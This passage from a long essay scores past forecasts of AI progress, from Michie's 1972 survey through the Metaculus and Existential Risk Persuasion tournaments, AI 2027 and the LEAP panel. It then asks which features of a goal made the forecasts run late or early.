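People also redefine goals after reaching them. Muehlhauser quotes a history of the field in which the first AI researchers believed that whoever understood great chess playing would understand the core of human thought. Deep Blue then won by a method that was useless for almost anything else, and people stopped treating chess as a test of intelligence. That was reasonable, and it didn't affect Simon's score, because he had named a specific event. Minsky had not, so if critics decide that the systems of 2026 are not what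 he meant, his goal will count as unmet and his ratio will grow every year.

Unreached goals distort the record in two ways. A historian may drop them because they have no final score. Removing Urmson's row along with translation and the MIT project would turn the table's median negative (−0.9). Or a historian may count every passed deadline as a failure while long forecasts can't yet be judged. Suppose that in 2000 one person expects a goal in ten years and another in a hundred, and that it arrives in 2040. Both are wrong, with ratios of 4 and 0.4, but from 2010 to 2040 only the first is known to be wrong.

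### Michie's survey

Surveys avoid some of these problems, since they include people who would never have published a forecast. The earliest known survey about human-level AI dates from 1972, and the British AI researcher Donald Michie published its results in 1973. The survey covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*. Michie said little about the method, and it isn't clear whether he ran the survey himself.

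Of those who answered, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later (figures are rounded).

Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, argues that these scientists were not especially optimistic. Their median answer was 50 years, while most surveys since 2005 have given 30 or 40. They had seen fewer decades of slow progress that might have made them cautious, yet almost three-quarters of their predictions had not been proved wrong when she wrote. Grace admits that the survey offered few options, so people who would have said 35 years may have rounded up to 50.

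The median answer of fifty years pointed to 2022. If the AI systems of 2026 count as human-level, the goal took 54 years and the median answer has an error ratio of 1.1. If the median respondent really expected it to take 35 years, the ratio is 1.5. Both are well below the 2.1 for the forecast Minsky made of a similar goal five years earlier. The 27% who expected success within twenty years were much further off, with ratios of at least 2.7. If the systems of 2026 don't count as human-level, all these figures are lower bounds.

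Public predictions from the period were more optimistic than the responses to Michie's survey. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* found six from before 1980, all of which put human-level AI less than thirty years away. Thirty years was the median for the whole collection, and if early and late forecasters had the same expectations, the chance of all six falling below it would be less than 2%. These public forecasters were clearly too optimistic, but Michie's survey covered about ten times as many people, so judging the computer scientists of 1972 by those six would exaggerate how wrong they were.

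The survey doesn't establish what most researchers believed in the 1950s. By 1972 the respondents had seen machine translation fail and Simon's chess deadline pass, and some may have been more optimistic before that.

### The collection of 95 predictions

The best-known study of public forecasts is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). It used a database that two researchers had compiled for the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The database held 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range.

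Of the 95 predictions, 34 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala took this as some support for the old joke that AI is always twenty years away, but they found none for the popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Repeating "twenty years" for decades is not always a mistake. Someone who thinks AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, if it hasn't arrived already, will always give it an even chance of arriving within the next twenty years. But they should become less confident in the 3.4% as the years pass without AI.

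Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, and that both looked just like 15 past predictions that had failed. Recent forecasts therefore probably contained the same errors as the old ones.

The first conclusion rested on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, pointed out that the public data had no column for who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how each prediction was made, and treated the 62 entries marked "expert authority" as the experts. That label covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist, therefore counted as an expert, while Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, did not. Kurzweil and four others were in both groups.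 Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and blamed a miscommunication about what the data meant. He noted that Grace could find the mistake only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

Armstrong then recounted the predictions by the forecasters' actual fields:

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
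| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", and thought that every group except "others" still favoured predictions of 10 to 25 years. But people working on general AI favour that range about twice as strongly as other AI researchers do, so the size of the cluster depends on whose predictions the compilers happened to collect.

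The comparison with failed predictions has a different flaw, which AI Impacts also identified. Even if forecasters behave the same way every decade, failed predictions should be shorter on average than the full set, because short predictions come due sooner. Suppose that in 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty. By 2015, three of the ten-year predictions have failed, along with two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. The failures average 17 years and the full set averages 20. If the two averages are the same, later forecasters must have been giving shorter timelines than earlier ones, so the match is no evidence that people kept making the same forecasts.

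AI Impacts also corrected the database itself, removing duplicates, survey results entered as one person's prediction, and some entries collected in a biased way. In one case, the compilers had recorded the people in a group who said AI would come within 70 years, but not those who said much later or never. These and other changes reduced the 95 predictions to 65, but the median date stayed at 2030. About half of the predictions have therefore not reached their dates, and nobody can yet say which way the collection as a whole erred.

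The remaining 65 don't represent AI researchers in general either. Muehlhauser traced about 70% of them to three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and a series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Most of the interviews appeared on LessWrong, a forum that MIRI had created.

Even a perfect survey of AI researchers would probably lean towards early dates, because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to enter the field. AI Impacts guesses in *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) that this moves the median date about two decades earlier, a larger shift than it attributes to selective publication. The same bias may have affected Michie's respondents, which makes their caution more striking.

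### Does studying famous predictions guarantee finding overconfidence?

Armstrong and Sotala later worked with ÓhÉigeartaigh on the case studies of famous predictions, including Dartmouth and Dreyfus. When Armstrong announced them on LessWrong, a reader objected to the choice of cases. The reader argued that if a group of experts had made very cautious claims in the 1960s, hardly anyone would remember them today, while experts who were spectacularly wrong become famous, as do outsiders who were surprisingly right. The reader concluded that a study of famous predictions was "bound to end up with many overconfident predictions", whatever most experts had believed.

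A reply under Armstrong, in *[LINK] The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* conceded that the concern about selection was a "very valid point", but added that overconfidence is almost universal and also seems to occur where selection is not a problem, as in polls at conferences.

That is a fair defence of the claim that experts are overconfident, but it doesn't show that they are too optimistic. According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, a poll at a 2006 conference asked when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of those who answered, 41% said in more than fifty years and another 41% said never. Many respondents were probably students, and some may have thought the question included consciousness. "Never" is a very confident answer, but if it is wrong, it is too pessimistic, whereas Simon was too optimistic.

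## What do forecasts that were scored show?

Selection bias matters less when someone records a set of forecasts, each with a date or a number, and later compares all of them with what happened. Accurate forecasts then count as much as spectacular failures. Seven such sets cover AI since 2016.

| Exercise | Forecasts made | Forecasters | Questions scored | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of machine learning researchers | 2016 | 352 | 32 | 6.5 years, to early 2023 |
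| Metaculus tournament on AI progress | from 2019 | 25–100 per question | 69 of 111 | 6 months to over 6 years |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 2022 | 169 | 38 of 172 | up to 3 years |
| AI Digest survey | around the start of 2025 | 421 | 10 of 11 | 1 year |
| *AI 2027* scenario | April 2025 | its authors | 15 | up to 9 months |
| Cotra's predictions | January 2026 | 1 | 10 | 1 year |
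| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) | from mid-2025 | 339 experts, plus superforecasters and the public | 5 so far | mostly to the end of 2026 |

Many of the questions concern benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which developers score AI systems.

### The surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks. These included folding laundry, writing a school history essay and beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds. In 2023 Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the researchers' median dates with what had happened and counted six milestones early and six late. The researchers had expected AI to manage the history essay in 2023, and Alexander judged that it did so that year. They were badly wrong only about Angry Birds, which they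 had been 90% sure AI would master by 2023.

Levermore (2023) scored the same survey another way. By his count, ten of the 32 milestones had happened by February 2023, and the researchers' probabilities implied about nine. He also calculated their Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability of an event and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The researchers got 0.21. Multiplying all their predicted waiting times by 1.5 would have worsened the score to about 0.27, and dividing them by 1.5 to 0.29, so on average the predicted waiting times were about right.

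The researchers were worse at predicting which milestones would come first. A forecaster who gave every milestone a 31% chance, the share that did happen, would have matched their score of 0.21, though nobody could have known that share in advance. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics.

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same questions. This time Alexander counted nine milestones that came earlier than predicted and none that came later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being reached so soon.

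No milestone could have been late when Alexander was writing in 2023, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024. The nine early milestones are better evidence than the absence of late ones, but three of them had already happened when the researchers answered. For example, the median answer for beating top poker players was 2027, but a program called Pluribus had done it in 2019. ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey, met five more that the researchers had put four to ten years away. If each of the 29 milestones still open had a 10% chance of happening that early, we would expect about three to have done so, and at least five did. But a single system met those five, so they are closer to one large mistake than to five separate ones.

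Alexander suggests that many respondents had no detailed view and gave a number of years that sounded reasonable. Between the two surveys, the typical date moved three years later, although six years had passed and AI had improved considerably. In both surveys, the researchers put tasks that sounded easy about three years away, moderately hard ones five to ten years away, and hard ones about fifty. Those answers made sense in 2016, but by 2022 some of the moderately hard tasks were only months away.

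Forecasts changed less than one might expect after ChatGPT's release. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a third survey, from October 2023, with 2,778 respondents. Since 2022, forecast dates had moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year. Of the 18 tasks comparable with 2016, 15 still had later dates than in the 2016 survey.

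Grace and colleagues doubt that their respondents are accurate forecasters, partly because the answers depend so much on how the question is worded. Respondents who named the year by which human-level machines would have a 50% chance of existing put it 17 years away overall, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years. Any error ratio for that forecast will therefore differ by a factor of two depending on which form of the question is used.

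The largest errors in these surveys were about mathematics. In 2016 the median researcher expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top journals in 2066. AI had solved many important open problems by October 2026, so the ratio of actual to predicted time is about 0.2. In December 2024 a survey asked more than 1,000 researchers when AI would solve a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium problem, and the median answer was about 2054 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, which makes the ratio 0.06.

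### The Metaculus tournament

In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, with prize money for accurate forecasts. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

The forecast for each question was a probability distribution, and Prieto noted the percentile at which the true value fell. If forecasters saw an 80% chance that the best score on a benchmark would be below 70, and it was 70, the result is at the 80th percentile. When forecasters have no bias, results should spread evenly from 0 to 100. If they expect too little progress, results will bunch towards the top.

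Across all 69 questions the spread was consistent with no bias. But this was partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out:

- **Benchmarks.** Forecasters expected too little progress.
- **Computing power.** They expected too much, for example in the total capacity of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers.
- **Publications.** They expected too many new papers in particular areas of machine learning.
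- **Economic measures.** They expected slightly too much, for example in the market value of technology companies, but the error was small enough to be chance.

The overall result therefore depends on the mix of questions. If Open Philanthropy had commissioned mostly benchmark questions, Prieto would have concluded that forecasters underestimated AI.

Prieto considers the idea that AI improves quickly on well-defined tests while its wider influence lags, but has doubts about it. Many of the fastest supercomputers run physical simulations and have little to do with AI, and the number of papers posted in a given six months depends on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT was released or soon after.

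The forecasts were not very accurate in either direction. They averaged 0.7 on a scale where treating every allowed value as equally likely scores zero, compared with about 2.2 for similar questions across Metaculus. About 30% of the forecasts scored below zero. When forecasters were too optimistic, they usually missed by a lot, with the outcome falling in the bottom tenth of their distribution more often than between there and the median.

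### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. They also forecast shorter-term questions, 38 of which had known answers by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that the two groups assigned to the AI results that occurred.

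| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

MATH and MMLU had already caught out the forecasters in a contest that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised in 2021.

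The Olympiad is the leading mathematics competition for school pupils. In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of its six problems, just enough for a gold medal. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that this revealed little new ability, because the five problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. A harder set of problems could have delayed the medal by a year, so the exact date was partly luck. But that is a weak defence of a forecast that gave gold by 2025 a 2.3% chance.

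Forecasts of the gold medal made nearer the time were much more accurate. DeepMind's AlphaProof reached the silver standard in July 2024. In early 2025, the 21 users who answered Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024) gave a median of December 2025. Models won gold in July 2025, but they were not yet available to the public, as the question required, so it was slightly harder to satisfy.

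The same participants expected too much progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million and 0.60 million. So general pessimism about technology does not explain the participants' low expectations for AI.

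Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

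These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change can't have worked for AI benchmarks on which scores rose so much. The trend rule is a more serious alternative, since we can apply it without deciding whether AI researchers are too hopeful or too cautious.

### Forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, invited its readers to forecast AI developments that year. Most of the 421 participants were early in their careers, and about three-quarters had professional or academic experience in AI. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The research group Epoch AI analysed the results. The last column of this table shows the actual gain over the year divided by the gain the median forecaster expected, so a figure above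 1 means faster change than forecast.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual gain ÷ expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Cybench (computer security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
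| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.1–0.2 |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall, but the accuracy on FrontierMath comes partly from combining two opposite errors. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast among people who answered before then was about 30 percentage points too low, and the median among those who answered afterwards was about 10 points too high. OSWorld's result is the hardest to interpret because its maintainers changed most of the tasks during the year.

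Some forecasters said they gave low figures for Cybench because they expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, which might suggest that a model was dangerous. For SWE-bench Verified, people expected companies to train hard because they liked to advertise their scores on it. Epoch AI considers that reasoning sound but can't fully explain why scores stopped at about 81%, even though models had collectively solved 87% of the problems.

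The revenue forecast was too low, and an out-of-date starting figure was only part of the reason. Many forecasters assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even from the companies' real starting point of about $6.4 billion, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion. Forecasters were also overconfident about revenue. Those who gave a range meant it to have an 80% chance of containing the answer. Their ranges contained it 70% to 87% of the time on the benchmarks, but only 58% of the time on revenue.

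AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models posed. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. A question about persuasion could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped that category.

Some forecasts for 2025 predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment by the AI Futures Project, compared 15 of the scenario's numerical predictions with what happened. It estimated that actual progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, an error ratio of about 1.5.

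AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation hit $500 billion in October instead of June. AI was speeding up software research less than predicted, mainly because AI 2027 had overestimated how much it was helping at the start. But OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

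The 65% figure is an average across categories of prediction. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but seven of the 15 concern computing power, which the authors consider less informative. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) revised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, a ratio of 1.1 to 1.4. Its authors helped to write *AI 2027*, so they were grading their own work. Todd adds that the scenario described what its authors thought was the single most likely course of events, and that their median dates were later. Progress slower than the scenario is therefore only weak evidence that they were too optimistic.

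### Forecasts for 2026

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra named two tasks in each of five areas, giving AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier one by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one. Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra's blog, reports how these forecasts stood on 13 August.

| Area | Task with an 80% chance | Status | Task with a 20% chance | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
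| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old | done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2* | not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | not done |
| Making games | Make a simple two-hour story game | probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour one | not done |
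| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | arguably done |

Several AI systems achieved perfect scores at the July Olympiad. Whether AI reached the journal paper milestone is a matter of interpretation. It had found proofs good enough for publication, but some mathematicians doubted that it could explain them well enough to write the paper alone. Cotra judged mathematics well ahead of the predictions, games a bit ahead, and logistics and video roughly on track. Overall, AI seemed to be reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted.

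The count is weaker evidence than that estimate suggests. Five tasks given an 80% chance and five given a 20% chance should produce five successes by the end of December. If these came at an even rate, about three would have happened by 13 August. The actual count was two on a strict reading and four on a generous one. Cotra also points out that the tasks had to be easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

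The LEAP panel has underestimated the pace of AI progress so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports the members' late-2025 forecasts for the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. But the set contained only 15 problems, as a reader noted in a comment. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and the four best models before it had each solved one.

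AI also soon reached or came close to the panel's year-end forecasts for time horizons. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long skilled people take to complete software tasks, then finds the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute told the panel that the best figure was 1.5 hours and asked what it would be at the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In 18 days, the record had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that experts expected over more than eight months.

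Todd, who is also on the LEAP panel, published the most recent scoring on 24 October. He had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was higher than most of the panel forecast. AI scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. Todd's own revenue forecast, $225 billion for the leading AI companies, may prove too high.

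He gives two reasons for his early mistakes. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and he had assumed that progress would fall partway back to the older, slower trend. He had also treated benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line. Near the bottom of the scale, a fixed amount of progress multiplies the score, so the same progress that raises a score from 2% to 4% would later raise it from 10% to 20%, not 12%.

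### Who came closest

Most of these forecasters underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise. The clear exception is SWE-bench Verified, where scores fell short of both the AI Digest median and the figure in *AI 2027*. But one better language model can raise scores on many tests at once, so the results are not independent, and a dozen surprising scores may come from only a few advances.

Scoring forecasts before their deadline also makes them look slower than they were. A forecast of 3 hours for the end of 2026 can prove too low in May, but a forecast of 12 hours can't prove too high until the year ends. This affects Todd's and Cotra's scoring, but not the 2025 survey or the 2022 tournament, where the scorers waited for the deadline.

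Forecasts of wider effects erred in both directions. Revenue was higher than forecast for both 2025 and 2026, while public concern, publications and OpenAI's valuation fell short. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

People who expected faster progress on benchmarks generally came closer. In the 2022 tournament, the experts gave the four AI results an average probability of 24.6%, while the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. Todd came closer than most of the LEAP panel on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro because he expected faster progress. *AI 2027*, however, predicted too much progress. Todd's rule of thumb for the leaders of AI companies is that whatever they expect in six months takes six to 18 months.

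In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate on the benchmark questions as people who expected it later, and the small difference favoured the later group. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think that the tests leave out most of what human-level AI would need. Similarly, participants' accuracy on the 38 questions in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with how large they thought the risks to humanity were, which is a reason to be careful about using these records to choose whom to trust on safety.

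## What separates the goals that ran late from those that came early?

No single feature of a goal explains why some forecasts were too optimistic and others too pessimistic. The table compares ten forecasts on six features that might matter, judged as of the date of each forecast. The date itself might also explain the difference, because most of the goals that ran late come from forecasts made before about 2012, and most of those that came early come from later forecasts.

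| Goal and year of estimate | Error ratio | Cheap to check | Plentiful data or simulator | Rare failures are costly | Physical world | Adapting opponent | Vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise simple objects, 1966 | about 50 | yes | no | no | sensing only | no | no |
| Translate general text, 1954 | 12 | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Beat the chess champion, 1957 | 4 | yes | yes | no | no | briefly | no |
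| Sell a car that needs no licensed driver, 2015 | at least 2.8 | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| "Substantially" solve AI, 1967 | 2.1 | no | no | unclear | partly | no | yes |
| Open a driverless taxi service, 2012 | 1.6 | no | partly | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Predict protein shapes, 2018 | 0.6 | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Turn left across traffic, 2004 | 0.4–0.5 | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |
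| Beat a top Go player, 2014 | 0.18 | yes | yes | no | no | briefly | no |
| Prove the Riemann hypothesis, 2025 | 0.03 | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |

Two of the estimates are reconstructions: the thirty years assumed for Levy and Murnane's left turn, and the extrapolation of protein scores from 2018. In mathematics, the data are existing proofs and solved problems. Driving counts as hard to check because it takes millions of miles to show that serious crashes are rare, even though anyone can see whether one trip went well.

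### Cheap checking, data and simulators

The three goals that have come earliest since 2012 were all easy to check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei proposes that how easily AI can be trained to do a task is proportional to how easily the answers can be verified. Ideally, everyone agrees on what a good answer is, a computer can check many answers at once within seconds, the check has little noise, and it can rank answers from worse to better. A neural network can then learn something from each of millions of attempts. Wei thinks this speed of iteration is why AI has progressed so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

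Protein structure fits the rule even though measuring a shape in the laboratory is slow, because biologists had already measured so many that DeepMind could check AlphaFold's practice predictions almost instantly. Wei describes the same approach in competition mathematics, where preparing an answer key in advance makes every later check trivial.

Chess is the clearest counterexample to Wei's law. Checkmate is easy to verify, and a program can play itself as often as its computer allows, yet Simon's goal took four times as long as he expected. Easy checking helps only when computers are fast enough and researchers know how to train programs on the results. Computers in 1957 were too slow to play many games, and Deep Blue relied heavily on chess knowledge that people had built into it. These limits could explain the delay without contradicting Wei's law, but the law can't be used to predict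 when such limits will be overcome.

In their records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*) found that differences in computing power account for 88% of the variation in playing strength. The programs' computing power grew by an average of 38% a year. At that rate, it rose more than 300,000-fold between Simon's talk and Deep Blue's victory. To fit the same growth into the ten years Simon predicted, computing power would have had to grow about 3.6-fold every year.

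Some recent goals also ran late even though success was easy to check. In 2016, researchers expected AI to master Angry Birds by 2023. It had not, although the game keeps score and a computer can run it endlessly. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, where automatic tests check whether a program has solved each problem, fell short of the forecasts for 2025.

### Opponents and vague goals

Chess and Go both involve an opponent, but the chess goal came late and the Go goal came early. Neither is a good test of whether opponents who adapt cause delay, because Kasparov had only six games to find a weakness in Deep Blue and Lee Sedol had only five to find one in AlphaGo. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program against KataGo for far longer, and it won almost every game. If Coulom had been asked in 2014 when a Go program would exist that no opponent could exploit, AlphaGo's victory would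 not have shown that the goal had been met. None of the ten forecasts is about a goal of that kind.

Vague goals tend to look late, partly because standards rise. Dostert's forecast for translation looks about six times worse if the output has to be understandable instead of just decipherable. But Simon's goal also ran late, even though he named an exact event. And a vague goal can come early. The 2016 survey asked about proving theorems worthy of top mathematics journals, a standard that leaves plenty of room for argument, and AI met it decades before the median date.

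### Why self-driving cars are the most informative case

Self-driving cars were late even though they had most of the advantages that could explain the early goals. Brin and Urmson made their forecasts in 2012 and 2015, when neural networks were already improving quickly. Investors supplied billions of dollars, and developers could collect data from test cars and drive in simulators. Modern methods, money and data were not enough to meet this goal early, since people still could not buy the car Urmson forecast by 2019.

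The most likely remaining causes of the delay in self-driving cars are that rare failures can kill people and that the car has to act in the physical world, among people whose behaviour it can't control. Driving has both features, so we can't tell from driving alone which of them caused the delay. Translation, chess and the MIT vision project had neither feature and were also late, so goals can be late for other reasons.

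The left turn is a counterexample in the other direction, because it has the same two features but arrived sooner than Levy and Murnane's argument implied. A feature can make a goal hard without making a forecast too optimistic, because a forecaster who knows about the difficulty can allow for it. Levy and Murnane overestimated the difficulty, while Brin and Urmson, whose cars already drove well most of the time, underestimated it.

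### Moravec's observation in 2026

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers play draughts or do intelligence tests at an adult level, and "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. If this is right, forecasters who judge tasks by how hard people find them will predict robots too early and mathematics too late.

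AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that nobody has tested the claim that tasks easy for people are hard for computers, and vice versa. A fair test would sample tasks of every kind, including those that don't fit the pattern. Tic-tac-toe is easy for both people and computers, while predicting stock prices is hard for both. AI researchers rarely discuss either sort, because the first is boring and the second seems hopeless, and the remaining tasks make the pattern look stronger than it is. Recognising objects in pictures was a standard example of a skill machines lacked until around 2012, when neural networks made rapid progress on it using ideas that were mostly older than Moravec's book.

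*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) defends a more careful version of this argument. The human genome contains about 400 megabytes of information, while a record of the brain's connections would take roughly 100 million megabytes, so evolution can't have specified each connection. It must have shaped the brain's general design and learning methods instead, with the most time and selection pressure to improve them for skills that are both ancient and important for survival, such as seeing and moving. Almost everyone is good at these skills, which is why they seem easy. Erdil suggests that AI will tend to take over a skill sooner if the best people are much better at it than the typical person, as they are at mathematical research.

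Erdil predicted in December 2024 that AI would automate the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering and digital art before the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. The order has held so far. In the autumn of 2026, Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, while another Claude model, Opus 5.5, squeezed a pen lid with a robot's gripper and the lid shot out of reach.

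The pen lid comes from an experiment in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026), in which nine general-purpose AI models controlled a real two-armed robot through six tasks, such as stacking bowls and putting objects in a safe. Each attempt was limited to 40 actions. The best models scored 45% to 48%, including partial credit for unfinished tasks. On the hardest task, the models' best configurations stood one bottle upright in 6 of 180 attempts and never stood up a second, though the bottles were awkwardly far from the robot. Even the stronger models sometimes made mistakes they could not undo, such as knocking an object off the table.

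But the gap is closing quickly. Leet and colleagues estimate that the best score doubled every 54 days between July and October 2026. That rate can't last on their test, because a score of 48% can double only once. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (Yang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period. It puts 44 robot-control systems and the tasks from four simulated benchmarks on a single scale. By October 2026 the best system's odds of success were about 18 times those of the best system in 2022. On a task where the older system succeeded half the time, the newer one would succeed 95% of the time. Since June 2026 the best system has improved about ten times as fast as before.

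OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had no robot training, came sixth in that ranking. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 later scored 65% on the hardest of the four benchmarks, while the best system that Yang and colleagues ranked scored 42%. Simulators leave out sagging arms and badly aligned cameras, which caused problems for every model on the real robot. Still, general-purpose models may improve at handling objects without a separate breakthrough in robotics.

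Moravec's observation is therefore a fairly good guide to the order in which AI has acquired skills, but a poor guide to how long the later ones will take. In the 1960 passage that Muehlhauser traced, Simon expected people to keep an advantage in rough surroundings. He had the order roughly right but the date wrong.

### Date and type of task

Of the table's forecasts about games, text and mathematics, the two from the 1950s were for goals that came later than predicted, and the two since 2014 were for goals that came earlier. This is weaker evidence than it looks that the date of a forecast matters, because the kinds of goals people forecast also changed. Early researchers predicted translation, vision and general intelligence, while most recent forecasts are about benchmarks, games and theorems. Also, the goals in recent long-range forecasts can't be late yet, because their predicted dates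 haven't passed.

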